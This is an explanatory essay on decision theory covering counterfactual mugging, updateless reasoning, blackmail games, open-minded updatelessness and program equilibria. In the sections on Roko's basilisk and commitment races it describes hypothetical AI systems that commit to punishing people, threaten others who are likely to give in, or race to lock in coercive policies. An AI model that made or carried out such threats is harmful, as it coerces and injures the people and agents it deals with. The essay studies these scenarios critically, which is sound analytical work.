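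Before the toss, a policy of paying was worth

0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950

on average, and a policy of refusing was worth nothing. An agent that follows the best earlier policy therefore hands over the $100, and gets nothing for it then or later.

Nesov rules out the easy reasons for paying. You will never see Omega again, so you have no reputation to protect. The coin is deterministic, so no version of you in a parallel branch of the universe has become $10,000 richer. You also couldn't have signed a contract in advance to forfeit $1,000 if you refused, because you didn't know about the game.

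According to LessWrong Wiki's *Counterfactual mugging*, CDT and EDT agents refuse to pay. Once an agent knows that the coin landed tails, paying neither causes anything good nor is evidence of it. A UDT agent pays. An FDT agent that follows Yudkowsky and Soares's formula also pays, because it still assigns heads a probability of one half.

With a fair coin and a prize of $10,000, the agent would pay any sum below $10,000, not just $100. It would pay the $100 even if the chance of heads had been only one in a hundred. Omega doesn't have to be a good predictor either. With a fair coin and a $100 payment, paying is the better policy as long as Omega is right more than 50.5% of the time, assuming it is equally accurate about people who would pay and people who would refuse.

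Commenters on Nesov's post soon proposed versions with higher stakes. In one, Omega would have explained how to build a safe superintelligence if the coin had landed heads, and now asks you to murder 15 people. One reply was that anyone who seems to be facing this choice is more likely to have gone insane than to be really facing it. That is sensible advice for a human, but another commenter pointed out that it avoids the question of what to do if you are sane.

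### Why an agent that refuses blackmail also pays Omega

The two decisions have the same structure:

| | The virus | Omega |
|---|---|---|
| What the agent has learned | the virus is out | the coin landed tails |
| Best act, given that | pay, which saves $50 million | refuse, which saves $100 |
| Best policy before learning it | refuse | pay |
| Where that policy gains | cases in which the researcher releases nothing | cases in which the coin lands heads |

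In both blackmail and the counterfactual mugging, the agent accepts a loss in its actual situation for the sake of situations it now knows it isn't in. This is more obvious in the mugging, because even if Omega predicts perfectly, its coin lands tails half the time, so half of all agents with the better policy end up $100 poorer. When a blackmailer predicts perfectly, the agent's defenders can say that its policy has made the bad situation impossible.

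*Two Types of Updatelessness* makes a related distinction based on who benefits when an agent chooses as its earlier self would have wanted. In some problems, such as a version of Newcomb's problem in which the agent can simulate the predictor, the deciding agent benefits. In the counterfactual mugging, the benefit goes to other possible selves, which the deciding agent no longer believes in. An agent that receives a mistaken blackmail message and refuses is in the same position as the agent in the counterfactual mugging.

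One might try to separate the two cases on the grounds that the agent's policy affects whether the virus is released but not how the coin lands. So perhaps an agent should update on the coin and keep its $100, but not update on the arrival of the message.

This works only if the blackmailer never makes a mistake. Suppose that in 1% of cases, chosen at random, the researcher's forecast fails and the virus goes out regardless. An agent that expects itself to refuse can infer from the message that this is one of those cases. The failure, like the coin, doesn't depend on its policy, so it updates on the failure and decides to pay. But if it expects itself to pay, the message is no evidence about whether the forecast failed. The release then had a 99% chance of depending on its policy, so it decides to refuse, and it can't settle on either answer. To refuse reliably, it has to ignore the evidence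 that the forecast failed, just as an agent that pays Omega ignores the evidence that the coin landed tails. An agent that refuses reliably therefore seems committed to paying Omega the $100 too, unless it refuses threats for some separate reason.

Whether this counts against the reasoning depends on how bad it is to pay Omega. One commenter on Nesov's post offers an everyday version to make paying look natural. A lottery has two $100 tickets left, one of which will win $10,000. The sellers call while you are out, your neighbour Bob buys one for you with his own money, and it loses. Most people would feel that they owe Bob $100. Other commenters reply that you will still live next door to Bob and want him to do such things again. Neither reason applies in the original problem, so the feeling about Bob only weakly supports paying Omega.

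Another argument changes the game so that Omega asks for $100 whichever way the coin lands, then gives you $10,000 if you would also have paid on the other result. An agent that always pays makes $9,900, and one that never pays makes nothing. This shows that it can be useful to care about what you would have done if things had gone differently. But an agent that always pays in this game comes out ahead however the coin lands, whereas in Nesov's game anyone who is asked and pays loses $100. Somebody who objects to paying for the benefit of selves that don't exist can therefore accept this argument and still refuse to pay in Nesov's game.

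### Where the probabilities come from

The figure of $4,950 depends on giving heads a probability of one half. *Counterfactual Mugging v. Subjective Probability* traces that probability to the time before Omega told the agent the result. But the agent didn't know about the game then either. To calculate $4,950, the agent has to forget how the coin landed while remembering that Omega exists and what its rules are. It may never have been in that state of knowledge.

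If the agent goes further back, it has to consider everybody it might have met. A commenter on Nesov's post imagines No-mega, who is just as honest and gives $10,000 to everybody who would have refused to pay Omega. Suppose that an agent will meet No-mega with probability p and Omega otherwise. A policy of paying Omega is worth (1 − p) × $4,950 on average, and a policy of refusing is worth p × $10,000. Paying is better only if p is below about 33%. (Another commenter makes it 9/29, or 31%, by counting the $100 as $1,000.)

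Unlike an updating agent that has met Omega, an updateless agent can't ignore No-mega, because whether No-mega rewards it depends on what it would do if it met Omega, and that is what it is now deciding. Defenders of paying reply that for every No-mega there might equally be a being with the opposite rule, and that the two cancel out. They do cancel if the prior gives them equal weight, but UDT leaves open what the prior should be.

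Even an unobjectionable prior can produce strange results if the agent never revises it. Demski's *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (2024) supposes that Omega returns a week after the mugging, makes the same request, and explains that it is still using last week's coin toss. The prior still assigns heads a probability of one half, so the expected-value calculation is unchanged and the agent pays again. If Omega returns every week, the agent will have paid $5,200 after a year over a single coin toss that it knew from the start had landed tails.

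### What not updating costs

An updateless agent still uses what it sees. Its policy can be to press the red button when it sees a red light and the blue button when it sees a blue one. When nobody is forecasting the agent, the best policy generally leads to the same acts as updating would.

A policy can also use evidence about a blackmailer. Suppose that the researcher with the virus may be one of two kinds. One kind forecasts perfectly and releases the virus only against agents that would pay. The other doesn't forecast, and releases it against everybody. If g is the probability of the first kind, paying always costs $100 million and refusing costs (1 − g) × $150 million on average. Refusing is better if g is above one third. (This is the f/t rule again, with t = 1 and f = 1 − g.)

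Suppose the agent's prior puts g at 1/2, so that always refusing costs $75 million on average. The agent will also see an independent report on the researcher, which is equally likely to be good or bad. The probability that the researcher forecasts is 4/5 after a good report and 1/5 after a bad one. The best policy is to refuse after a good report, at an average cost of $30 million, and to pay $100 million after a bad one. This policy costs $65 million on average, $10 million less than always refusing. The agent can follow it without updating its prior, because the policy specifies in advance what to do after each kind of report.

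This works because the prior already contained the report and said correctly what each result would indicate. It fails if the agent later meets a consideration that its prior left out. Suppose that nobody who built the agent had thought about researchers who release viruses out of spite. The agent's prior put g at 1/2, but with this possibility included, it would now say 1/5. Three kinds of agent then do the following:

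| Agent | What it does | Average loss if g = 1/2 is right | Average loss if g = 1/5 is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Updateless, with a fixed prior of 1/2 | refuses | $75 million | $120 million |
| Updating, chooses an act after the message | pays | $100 million | $100 million |
| Chooses a policy from a corrected prior | refuses at 1/2, pays at 1/5 | $75 million | $100 million |

Judged by its current beliefs, the fixed agent loses $20 million more than it needs to. The updating agent does better than the fixed one here, but only by luck, since it would have paid at any value of g. The agent in the last row does best in both columns. It is hard to say when an agent should correct its prior in this way and when it should keep the old one, because an agent that "corrected" its prior whenever it learned how a coin had landed would be an updating agent.

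### Agents that update on some things

An agent can be updateless about some information and update on the rest, so many theories lie between the extremes. One natural place to draw the line is between observation and calculation. The agent would ignore how coins land when it chooses a policy, but accept whatever it works out by thinking.

This matters because Omega can use a mathematical fact instead of a coin. It might ask for the $100 if the trillionth digit of pi is odd and pay the $10,000 if it is even. An agent that hasn't worked out the digit gives each possibility a probability of one half and wants to be an agent that pays. If it is updateless about mathematics too, it pays even after it has calculated that the digit is odd. But then its prior has to give weight to a mathematical impossibility, and it is unclear which impossibilities should get weight, or how much. An agent that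 updates on calculations avoids this problem, and it never has a reason to reason less carefully. It misses out on the $10,000 when the digit is even, but its defenders accept this because such games are rare. Critics answer that bargaining between agents that model each other often has a similar structure, and that observation and calculation can't be sharply separated.

Another scheme divides the agent into two parts that learn at different speeds. A simple part, which has done little thinking and learns much more slowly, chooses policies for a more powerful part to follow. The whole agent then pays Omega for a long time, and may eventually stop.

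### Open-minded updatelessness

*Open-minded updatelessness* (Macé, Clifton and Kollin, 2023) distinguishes being uncertain about a possibility from never having thought of it. A closed-minded updateless agent ignores new possibilities and keeps to its plan. When an open-minded one thinks of a new possibility, it works out what prior it should have started with if it had been aware of everything it is aware of now, then follows the policy that would have been best under that prior. It still doesn't update on ordinary observations, so it continues to pay Omega.

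One example is a game of Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each can swerve or dare. One driver moves first, but she can predict what the other will do and chooses her best response to it. If the predictor dares, the other driver loses 1 by swerving and 10 by daring, since they crash. If the predictor swerves, the other driver loses nothing by daring. This works like blackmail, where the predictor threatens by daring and the other driver gives in by swerving. If the other driver's policy is to dare whatever happens, the predictor will swerve.

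Some predictors may also be crazy and dare no matter what. If the probability of meeting one is k, an agent whose policy is to dare loses 10k on average, and an agent whose policy is to swerve when the predictor dares loses 1. Daring is therefore better only if k is below one tenth.

Now suppose the driver has never thought of crazy predictors. She plans to dare, expects the predictor to swerve, and sees the predictor dare instead. She realizes only then that some predictors might be crazy. If she is closed-minded, she dares anyway. If she is open-minded, she asks what probability she should have given to crazy predictors from the start. Macé and colleagues use one half as a deliberately simple example. This is above one tenth, so she swerves and loses 1. Daring would have lost her 5 on average.

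But a normal predictor can foresee this. It dares so that she will think of crazy predictors, and she swerves. She loses 1, whereas sticking to her plan against a normal predictor would have lost her nothing. Macé and colleagues define a second kind of open-minded agent that returns to its old policy whenever revising it would let somebody exploit the agent like this. That agent dares, and crashes whenever the predictor really is crazy. They show that an agent can't always be both unexploitable and best by its corrected prior, and they prefer that it be best by its corrected prior.

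One objection to *Open-Minded Updatelessness* is that an agent loses value by revoking a commitment. The reply in the comments is that the agent gives up no expected value, because it does what would have been best according to the prior it now thinks it should have had. This is right about the average, given the corrected prior.

But a critic pointed out that a threatener can then get what it wants by controlling what its target thinks of. The reply was that others gain only by making the agent aware of things it would have wanted to be aware of from the start. This seems too generous to the threatener. An honest researcher with a virus might mention every reason to think that some researchers don't forecast, and leave out every reason to think that they do. Each reason mentioned could be worth knowing, but together they could still leave the agent with a worse prior than it began with.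 An open-minded agent therefore has to consider who is drawing its attention to a possibility, and why.

Macé and colleagues also leave open whether such an agent would stay open-minded if it could rewrite itself. It might prefer a closed mind because a fixed policy takes less computation, or because it fears what it may come to believe. Other agents may also find a fixed policy easier to simulate, which would make it a more effective commitment. (A closed mind can be impossible to keep, for instance when the agent learns of a rule that forbids the act it had planned.)

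Open-mindedness probably doesn't stop the weekly payments to Omega, because the agent had thought of tails from the beginning, so seeing tails doesn't make it aware of anything new. A comment on *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* describes a second way of revising the prior, which is to reflect on the principles for choosing priors. An agent might then decide that its prior shouldn't give so much weight to a coin it has known about for a year. But it would need a principle that lets it discount this coin without also discounting the possibility that the blackmailer would have left it alone.

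### Soto's criticism and Yudkowsky's reply

Martín Soto, who has worked with Demski on updateless reasoning about mathematics, doubts that any theory can avoid this difficulty. An agent that lets its actions depend on a piece of information can respond better to its situation, but anyone who can predict this dependence or control the information can exploit the agent. For example, an agent that gives way whenever it sees that the other driver is daring avoids crashes, but it also encourages other drivers to be daring.

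Soto argues that an agent faces the same problem if it learns everything first and decides afterwards which information to use. If that decision depends on the information, others can exploit that dependence too. If it doesn't, the agent is deciding from its prior, which may lead to a bad decision. He thinks the danger is greatest for agents that fix their policies early, when they know little, because they fear others will commit first. He compares a fully updateless agent to a gambler who stakes everything on the bet with the highest average return and usually goes broke. He grants that updating agents may also go broke, because others exploit them.

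In a comment on Soto's argument, Yudkowsky objected to the idea that updateless agents refuse to learn things or are afraid of information. For such an agent, he wrote, learning means reacting to news as its past self would have wanted it to in that situation. So it never needs to stay ignorant, except in the unusual case where somebody punishes agents for knowing something. On this view, updatelessness protects an agent from being harmed by what it knows. For example, an agent that has calculated the digit of pi can still pay Omega.

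Soto agreed. He said he had exaggerated the fear of information for lay readers, and that his real point was about choosing in advance which information an agent's actions should depend on. Agents with different priors will choose differently, and he saw no convincing argument that they would all make good or compatible choices.

These positions are largely compatible. Yudkowsky is right about what an updateless agent can do with information that its prior allowed for, as the example of the report on the researcher shows. Soto is right that this doesn't help when the prior is wrong, as in the example where g falls to 1/5. They disagree about how often capable agents would commit to policies while their priors were still poor. Yudkowsky expects such agents to avoid this, while Soto thinks the problem gets worse as agents become more capable, because each has to deal with others as sophisticated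 as itself.

### Roko's argument

If an agent takes account of decisions that its own decision doesn't cause, it may seem open to threats from agents that don't exist yet. A LessWrong user called Roko argued this in July 2010, in what became known as Roko's basilisk. He imagined a powerful AI system that carries out what humanity would want after longer reflection. Such a system would do more good the sooner it existed, so it might commit itself to punishing everybody who had known about the dangers facing humanity and hadn't given all their spare income to reducing them. People who had thought about the argument would be the most likely victims, because they were best able to work out what the system would do. Roko took this as a reason not to build such a system.

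LessWrong's own account of the episode reduces it to two agents. The earlier agent knows the later one's source code and is certain that the later one will exist. The code specifies that the later agent will do things the earlier one likes if the earlier one has left it a large sum, and things the earlier one dislikes otherwise. The earlier agent learns of this threat by reading the code, so no message passes between them.

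If the later agent follows CDT, the earlier one can ignore this. By the time the later agent runs, the earlier one has either left the money or not. Punishing it would use up resources and couldn't cause a payment in the past, so a CDT agent won't do it, and anybody who reads its code can see that. (A CDT agent on the receiving end has no other protection. If it were certain that the punishment would follow, it would pay, as it does with the virus.)

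A later agent that follows FDT or UDT can't dismiss the plan so quickly. The earlier agent has read the later agent's code accurately, so if the later agent's decision function returned "punish those who didn't pay", the earlier agent would have foreseen punishment. If the earlier agent pays whenever it foresees punishment, that output earns the later agent money, even though the payment comes first. The later agent therefore has to consider how the earlier one responds. Two copies of a program cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma by the same kind of reasoning.

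The earlier agent can protect itself with a policy of refusing even when it foresees punishment. The later agent then gains nothing from a policy of punishing and is better off without one.

As with Alice's button, refusal removes the incentive only if punishing has some downside for the later agent and that agent doesn't enjoy punishing for its own sake. The later agent must also be able to tell which agents would refuse, since otherwise it may threaten everybody because enough of them give in. Finally, it has to take the earlier agent's policy into account before it settles its own, and it may try to avoid doing so by committing itself first.

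Yudkowsky first responded, in 2010, with an angry comment saying that a distant superintelligence could have a motive to carry out such a threat only if people thought about it in enough detail. He considered it obvious that an agent should accept every acausal trade that benefits both sides and ignore all acausal blackmail, though he admitted that nobody had proved this formally. (A trade or threat is acausal if it works only through the parties' reasoning about each other.) He deleted the post and banned the subject from LessWrong for several years. This drew attention to the argument and led many outsiders to think that the site's users believed it, although according to LessWrong's account they had mostly rejected it.

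In 2014 Yudkowsky gave a fuller answer. The later agent would most like people to believe the threat without having to carry it out. To be threatened effectively, a person would have to know the later agent well enough to rule out this bluff. Yudkowsky thought that nobody on Earth had that knowledge or could acquire it. Two AI systems with access to each other's code might gain such knowledge in order to cooperate, but he saw no reason for a target to seek it just to give a blackmailer a motive.

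This reply is strong for humans, who can't read the code of a machine that nobody has written. It is weaker for programs that can read each other's code, because it depends on not knowing the other agent's code, and they may know it. They would have to rely on the policy of refusing blackmail instead.

An agent that can keep a promise when doing so no longer benefits it can also carry out a threat. If it hands Omega $100 because of an earlier policy, it can for the same reason spend $500 to press a button after its victim has refused. LessWrong's account makes this point about commitments in general, and concludes that the best response is to commit credibly to never giving in. It adds that nobody has proved that UDT or its relatives would give in to blackmail, and nobody has formally defined an equilibrium free of blackmail.

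## When the threatener has also committed

In the cases so far, only the target has chosen a policy. But the researcher with the virus can choose one too, such as ignoring the forecast and threatening everybody. Refusing doesn't deter a researcher like that, so a target that refuses loses $150 million instead of the $100 million it would have lost by paying.

### A game that the better predictor loses

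Soares and Fallenstein discuss a game, which they credit to Vladimir Slepnev, in which adapting to the other player is a disadvantage. Two players each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player gets their own number in dollars. Otherwise, neither gets anything. One player is a human, and the other is a UDT agent that can fully simulate the human.

The human doesn't quite know how UDT works, but has heard that it predicts very well. She writes 9, reasoning that the agent will foresee this and write 1, since any higher number would earn it nothing. The agent simulates her, sees that she will write 9, and writes 1. Soares and Fallenstein find it unsatisfactory that an agent can lose money by being better at prediction.

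Any two numbers that add up to exactly 10 are stable, meaning neither player could gain by changing only their own. The human gets the larger share because the agent's number depends on hers and not the other way around. She would do equally well against an agent that couldn't predict her choice if she showed it her 9 and left the room before it wrote anything.

The predictor doesn't have to be perfect. *Agent-Simulates-Predictor Variant of the Prisoner's Dilemma* shrinks the game so that the sum may not exceed 3 and the real choice is between 1 and 2. A player who writes 1 gets $1 for certain. A player who writes 2 gets $2 if the predictor foresees it and writes 1, and nothing if the predictor wrongly expects a 1. If the predictor is right with probability p, writing 2 earns $2p on average, which exceeds $1 when p is above one half.

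Commenters there pointed out that the game is closer to Chicken than to the Prisoner's Dilemma, because writing 1 is the best reply to a player who writes 2. One added that a rock resting on the accelerator would beat any intelligent driver at Chicken. Another objected that a rock can't win because it has no preferences about how the game ends. The objection seems right about the rock, but the human in Slepnev's game cares about the money and gets $9 the same way.

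Something similar happens in Newcomb's problem when the agent can predict the predictor. The agent works out what is in the opaque box, treats it as fixed, and takes both boxes. Even a weak predictor can foresee this and leave the opaque box empty. A comment on *agents that can predict their newcomb predictor* calls it worrisome that, in a formal model of this problem, the agent can prove that taking one box would earn it nothing but can't prove that it would earn the million.

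In the number game, a UDT agent's policy of always writing 5 would deter a human from writing 9 if she looked at the policy first. The human in the story instead relies on a general belief about good predictors and would have written 9 whatever the agent's policy was, so writing 1 is the best policy against her. Suppose a fraction q of humans would learn of the policy and write 5, and the rest would write 9 regardless. Always writing 5 then earns $5q on average and writing 1 earns $1, so always writing 5 is better if more than 20% of humans adapt.

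### Two policies on each side

Blackmail has the same structure once the blackmailer has a choice of policies. Suppose the researcher forecasts perfectly and can either threaten everybody or threaten only the agents that would pay. The target can either refuse or pay when threatened. These are the results in millions of dollars, with the target's first:

| | Target refuses | Target pays |
|---|---|---|
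| Researcher threatens everybody | −150, −150 | −100, +100 |
| Researcher threatens only payers | 0, 0 | −100, +100 |

Two of the four outcomes are stable:

- The researcher threatens only payers, and the target refuses. If the target began to pay, it would lose $100 million. If the researcher began to threaten everybody, both would lose $150 million.
- The researcher threatens everybody, and the target pays. If the target began to refuse, it would lose another $50 million. The researcher already gets $100 million and would gain nothing by becoming selective.

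The target is $100 million better off in the first outcome, and the researcher is $100 million better off in the second.

The second outcome is less secure. Threatening only payers never earns the researcher less against a given target, and it saves $150 million if the target is a refuser. A researcher who sees any chance of a refusal therefore has a reason to switch to threatening only payers. But if the target notices the change, it will start refusing, and the researcher will lose the $100 million. The value of threatening everybody therefore depends on whether targets adapt to the researcher's policy.

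Policy selection doesn't settle this, because it specifies how each agent should respond to the way the other decides, but not which of them should respond. A UDT target asks what the researcher would do if the target's policy were to refuse. If the researcher's decision depends on a forecast of the target, the researcher would send no virus, so the target refuses. If the researcher has resolved to threaten everybody without considering the target, the researcher would send the virus anyway, so the target pays. A UDT researcher asks the corresponding question about the target.

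Running the same program helps the threatener and target only a little. The program chooses what to do in both roles at once. If it is equally likely to be in either role, it will avoid threatening everybody as the threatener while refusing to pay as the target, because that combination loses $150 million in each role. The other combinations do no more than move $100 million from one copy to the other, so they are equally good on average. Any cost of writing the virus would therefore favor making no threats.

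In practice, neither side is likely to know the other's policy. As in the earlier case of a researcher who might not forecast, the target does better by refusing if fewer than two thirds of researchers threaten everybody. Suppose a share r of targets always refuse, while the rest pay when they see that the researcher threatens everybody and refuse when they see that the researcher is selective. A selective researcher earns nothing from either kind of target. A researcher who threatens everybody earns (1 − r) × 100 − r × 150 per target on average, which is positive if r is below 40%.

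Both sides can therefore have good reason to stand firm at the same time. If the researcher thinks r is 30%, threatening everybody is worth $25 million on average. If the target thinks that only half of researchers threaten everybody, it does better to refuse. When these two meet, each loses $150 million, although each has chosen the best policy by its own estimate.

### Commitment races

If the side that adapts does worse, each side wants to settle its policy before it learns about the other's. *The Commitment Races problem*, by AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, describes what may follow when agents choose only by expected consequences and don't care how their options came about, for instance whether somebody created a bad situation on purpose. Kokotajlo calls such agents bullies, because they threaten anybody who is likely to give in and unlikely to retaliate, and cowards, because they give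 in to credible threats unless their reputation is at stake.

When two of these agents play Chicken, the first to throw the steering wheel out of the window wins. An agent counts as first if it commits before it has worked out what the other has committed to, regardless of clock time. An agent can therefore win by thinking less, as the human did in the number game. Becoming updateless is like making many commitments at once, so agents have a reason to do it early, while they still know little.

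Two agents may also commit without knowing about each other's commitments and end up in conflict. In Kokotajlo's example, two AI systems each resolve to punish bullying severely but define it differently. One counts any demand above the Nash bargaining solution as bullying, and the other counts any demand above the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. The Nash solution maximises the product of the two sides' gains, while the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each side the same fraction of the largest gain it could have got.

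These can conflict. Suppose A and B are sharing the proceeds of a project. B can have $10 as long as A takes no more than $5. After that, each further dollar for A costs B $2, until A has $10 and B has nothing. The Nash solution gives A $5 and B $10, while the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives them about $6.67 each. If B follows the Nash solution and A follows the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, each sees the other as a bully, even though both are asking for what they sincerely consider fair.

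Kokotajlo argues that even capable agents might make such a crude commitment, because the race to commit first rewards them for committing before they have thought carefully. So they may be less wise when they commit than they will be later, or than we are now. Each agent benefits from committing early, even though all of them would be better off if everybody waited.

Another objection is that ruinous threats are rare among people. Kokotajlo replies that a program can bind itself by editing its code, which people can't do, and can prove that it has done so. A program may also be harder to retaliate against and care less about its reputation. He isn't certain that commitment races will be a serious problem, and doesn't claim that disaster is the default outcome.

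The other side also has to learn of a commitment for it to work. In Chicken, throwing away the steering wheel is pointless if the other driver is blindfolded, and a blackmail target could similarly avoid learning what blackmailers have committed to. But a blindfolded driver has to act on prior beliefs, so putting on the blindfold is itself an early commitment, and two blindfolded drivers can still crash.

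### Yudkowsky's reply and the symmetry argument

Yudkowsky replied that commitment races occur only between agents that act foolishly when they meet somebody who seems committed. If two players have $10 to share and one demands more than a fair half, the other can accept just rarely enough that the demand earns no more on average than asking for half would. Who committed first then makes no difference.

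He recalled that he began working on decision theory because he doubted that two perfectly rational agents who knew all about each other would have to defect in the Prisoner's Dilemma. He recommended being just as suspicious of the idea that whoever commits first must get $9 and leave the other $1, especially if this means that the agent with less computing power wins.

Kokotajlo largely agreed about agents that deserve to be called rational, but worried that people might build systems that aren't, or that a system might get caught in a race before it had improved its own decision theory. Wei Dai was less sure that a good solution exists even in theory. He had thought about the problem on and off since 2009 without much progress, and didn't see how to turn Yudkowsky's answer for one game into a general decision theory. Yudkowsky acknowledged a structural problem he couldn't solve, and said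 he was describing properties that a solution should have.

Critics object that a threatener can use the same reasoning as its target. The target wants to commit to never giving in, whatever the threatener has committed to, so that the threatener will adapt and leave it alone. The threatener can likewise commit to always threatening, whatever the target has committed to, so that the target will adapt and pay.

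This also applies to demands for a fair share. If one player penalises every demand above $5, the other can penalise everyone who doesn't accept that $9 is fair. Yudkowsky responds that an agent should refuse such an opponent outright, so that the opponent gains nothing by cunning. This protects the agent from exploitation, but the agent gains nothing either, and with the virus it would lose $150 million. Yudkowsky therefore shows that an agent needn't give way to everyone who commits first, but not that two stubborn agents will avoid a crash. To avoid one, they would have to agree beforehand on what is fair, or at least expect each other to reason in the same way.

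Adding conditions to a commitment doesn't remove the symmetry. A target might resolve to refuse all threats, with exceptions for cases it hasn't thought of yet. Someone who threatens everyone, regardless of how they will respond, seems to warrant an exception, since refusing achieves nothing. But a target that makes this exception has given in to the policy it wanted to deter.

The two sides are symmetrical in what they want from each other, but not in what they stand to lose. If holding firm is cheaper for one side, it can do so on weaker evidence that the other will adapt. The earlier cases differ a great deal in this respect:

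| Case | Threatening everybody is profitable if this share of targets adapt and pay | Refusing is the better policy if this share of threateners threaten everybody |
|---|---|---|
| The virus | more than 60% | less than 67% |
| Mechanical Blackmail | more than 99.9% | less than 0.1% |
| Alice's button | more than 33% | less than 10% |

Suppose each side thinks the other is as likely to adapt as to hold firm. With the virus, the researcher would lose money by threatening everybody and the target does better to refuse, so the researcher makes no threat. With Alice's button, threatening everybody is profitable and Bob should pay. In Mechanical Blackmail, threatening everybody would be far too expensive, but the target should still pay, and a selective blackmailer who foresees this will threaten the target. So under this much uncertainty, a target can refuse a large demand that is expensive to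 enforce, while small demands tend to succeed.

Other facts can break the symmetry. Targets can agree among themselves to refuse, which makes a policy of threatening everybody less attractive, but a threatener with very little to lose has less reason to back down. Nobody seems to have shown that these facts favor targets in general.

### Whether an updateless agent would make threats

A CDT agent gains nothing by carrying out a threat after a refusal, so it needs a machine like the virus to make the threat credible. An updateless agent doesn't need the machine, because it carries out the threat for the same reason that it hands Omega $100.

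An updateless agent makes threats if it expects, under its prior, that enough targets will adapt and pay. It also gives in to threats that, under its prior, don't depend on its own policy. Kokotajlo's bully and coward can therefore both be updateless, and an agent's resistance to blackmail is no evidence that it won't blackmail others.

A theory could allow promises without allowing threats. David Gauthier contrasts the two in "Assure and Threaten" (1994), which Soares and Fallenstein cite. He distinguishes them with a test that lets an agent abandon a commitment if keeping it would leave the agent worse off than never having made it.

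Suppose you can take $1 for yourself or give me $3, and tomorrow I will have the same choice. I assure you that if you give me $3 today, I will give you $3 tomorrow. Once you have given it to me, keeping my word costs me the $1 I could have taken, but I still have $3, and without the assurance I would have had only $1. By the test, I should keep my word. The test also implies that Alice should not press the button if Bob refuses, because pressing it would leave her $500 worse off than if she had never threatened him.

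An agent known to follow this test can make believable promises but not believable threats, unless a machine carries them out. A society of such agents would be peaceful. But the test also lets a target pay up, so these agents would be easy victims for anyone who didn't follow it. UDT gives a different verdict because it averages over all the targets, including those who paid, and their payments outweigh the $500 that Alice loses on Bob.

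Ten years before Gauthier's article, the philosopher Derek Parfit considered people who can't deceive each other about their dispositions. He wrote that people in such a society would benefit from becoming somebody who always carries out threats, and that the answer to such people is to become somebody who always ignores threats. He thought it would probably be best for everyone to be trustworthy and to ignore threats.

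In Parfit's example, you and I share an island, and you force me to work for you by threatening to blow it up. I free myself by visibly becoming a person who ignores threats. Parfit remarks that you foolishly did not threaten to ignore this change in me. If you had, we would both have been committed, and my change of character would have led to the island's destruction instead of my freedom.

### Making an example of people who refuse

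A blackmailer who deals with many people may have a reason to threaten even those who are certain to refuse. *Blackmail, continued* compares this to American prosecutors who pile up charges so that defendants will plead guilty to a lesser one. The tactic works only if defendants believe the threat, so when someone refuses the deal, prosecutors must occasionally go to trial and get a very long sentence. A defendant who announces that they will never accept a deal may become the one prosecutors make an example of.

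Suppose Alice can use her button to threaten 1,000 people who would pay and 10 who would refuse, and she knows which are which. If she threatens them all and presses the button on the refusers, she spends $5,000 and collects $1 million. Sparing the refusers would save her the $5,000, but some of the others may see this and claim to be refusers too. If more than five of them stop paying, she loses more than she saved.

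Refusing doesn't help here, even though Alice perfectly predicts which individuals will refuse, because she will threaten them either way. A UDT agent loses $10,000 by refusing and $1,000 by paying, so it pays. *Blackmail, continued* likewise concludes that even a perfect UDT agent must sometimes give in.

If everybody were a UDT agent, they would all refuse and Alice would gain nothing by threatening them. A smaller group may be enough to stop her if its members decide together. Alice profits from threatening everybody only if more than a third of them pay, so the group has to include about two thirds of her targets. Ten agents among 1,000 others can't do this by themselves.

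Commenters suggested that the refusers could instead make themselves recognisable. If Alice could tell them apart from people who were only pretending, she could spare them without losing her other victims. But this would protect the refusers only if the other victims knew that she could tell the difference. Otherwise they might see a refuser go unpunished and refuse too.

Another suggestion was for the targets to pool their money and reward whoever would lose least by refusing. This could work well against a blackmailer with limited capacity. One commenter had seen estimates that more than 90% of American criminal cases end in plea bargains, so the courts couldn't cope if all those defendants insisted on a trial. But each defendant gains by accepting a plea bargain while the others hold out, so the group is hard to keep together.

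### Programs that read each other's code

Game theorists have studied what happens when both sides can examine each other's policies. In a program game, each player submits a program, and each program receives the other's source code before it chooses a move. A program equilibrium is a pair of programs in which neither player could gain by submitting a different one. Caspar Oesterheld, who works on such games at Carnegie Mellon University, reviewed the subject in episode 49 of Daniel Filan's podcast AXRP in February 2026.

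In Oesterheld's version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player can either take $1 or give the other player $3. Normally both take the $1. If each instead submits a program that gives the $3 when the other program is identical to it and takes the $1 otherwise, each gets $3. A player who submits anything else gets at most $1, so neither has a reason to switch.

The same trick can sustain many other outcomes. According to a folk theorem, these include any outcome in which each player gets at least what they could secure while the others were punishing them. In Oesterheld's example, one player's program cooperates 60% of the time and the other's always cooperates, so the first player gets $3.40 on average and the second only $1.80. The second player accepts this because the first player's program would otherwise always defect, leaving the second with $1.

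Both stable outcomes of the blackmail game meet the theorem's condition. The researcher can always get 0 by not releasing the virus, and the target can always limit its loss to $100 million by paying. Programs can therefore sustain either the outcome with no threats, where both get 0, or the one in which the target pays $100 million. Letting the two sides read each other's code makes the outcome without threats possible but doesn't guarantee it.

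Most later research has looked for programs that are less fragile than these, such as programs that search for proofs about each other. Oesterheld pointed out to Filan that it matters what such programs try to prove. If a program does A whenever it can prove that its opponent does A, two copies will both do A, whether A is cooperating or defecting. The designer therefore has to choose a good outcome for the program to try to prove. In a blackmail case, the two sides' designers would want to choose different outcomes.

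Oesterheld's program cooperates immediately with some small probability, and otherwise simulates its opponent and copies the action the simulation predicts. The chance of immediate cooperation ensures that the chain of simulations eventually ends. This approach rewards opponents for cooperating, but it doesn't determine who should give way when the two sides want different outcomes.

In the interview, Oesterheld said that robustness is still an intuitive idea in this research and, unlike Nash equilibrium, has no formal definition. He considers program games quite a direct model of how AI systems may deal with each other, because their owners could publish the code. He also compared program games to dealings between countries, where a rule against negotiating with terrorists is a bit like a line of public source code.

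If only one side publishes its code, that side in effect moves first. Publishing a policy of refusing blackmail therefore helps an agent as long as the blackmailer reads the policy and hasn't already committed.

### Delaying commitments

One proposal for preventing crashes is to make commitments provisional at first. Agents register their commitments with a shared system, such as a blockchain or an international body, which records the order in which they arrive. Each commitment becomes binding only after a fixed delay. Before the delay ends, each agent submits a sealed decision to keep or withdraw its commitment, and only the agent that registered later can make its decision depend on the other's.

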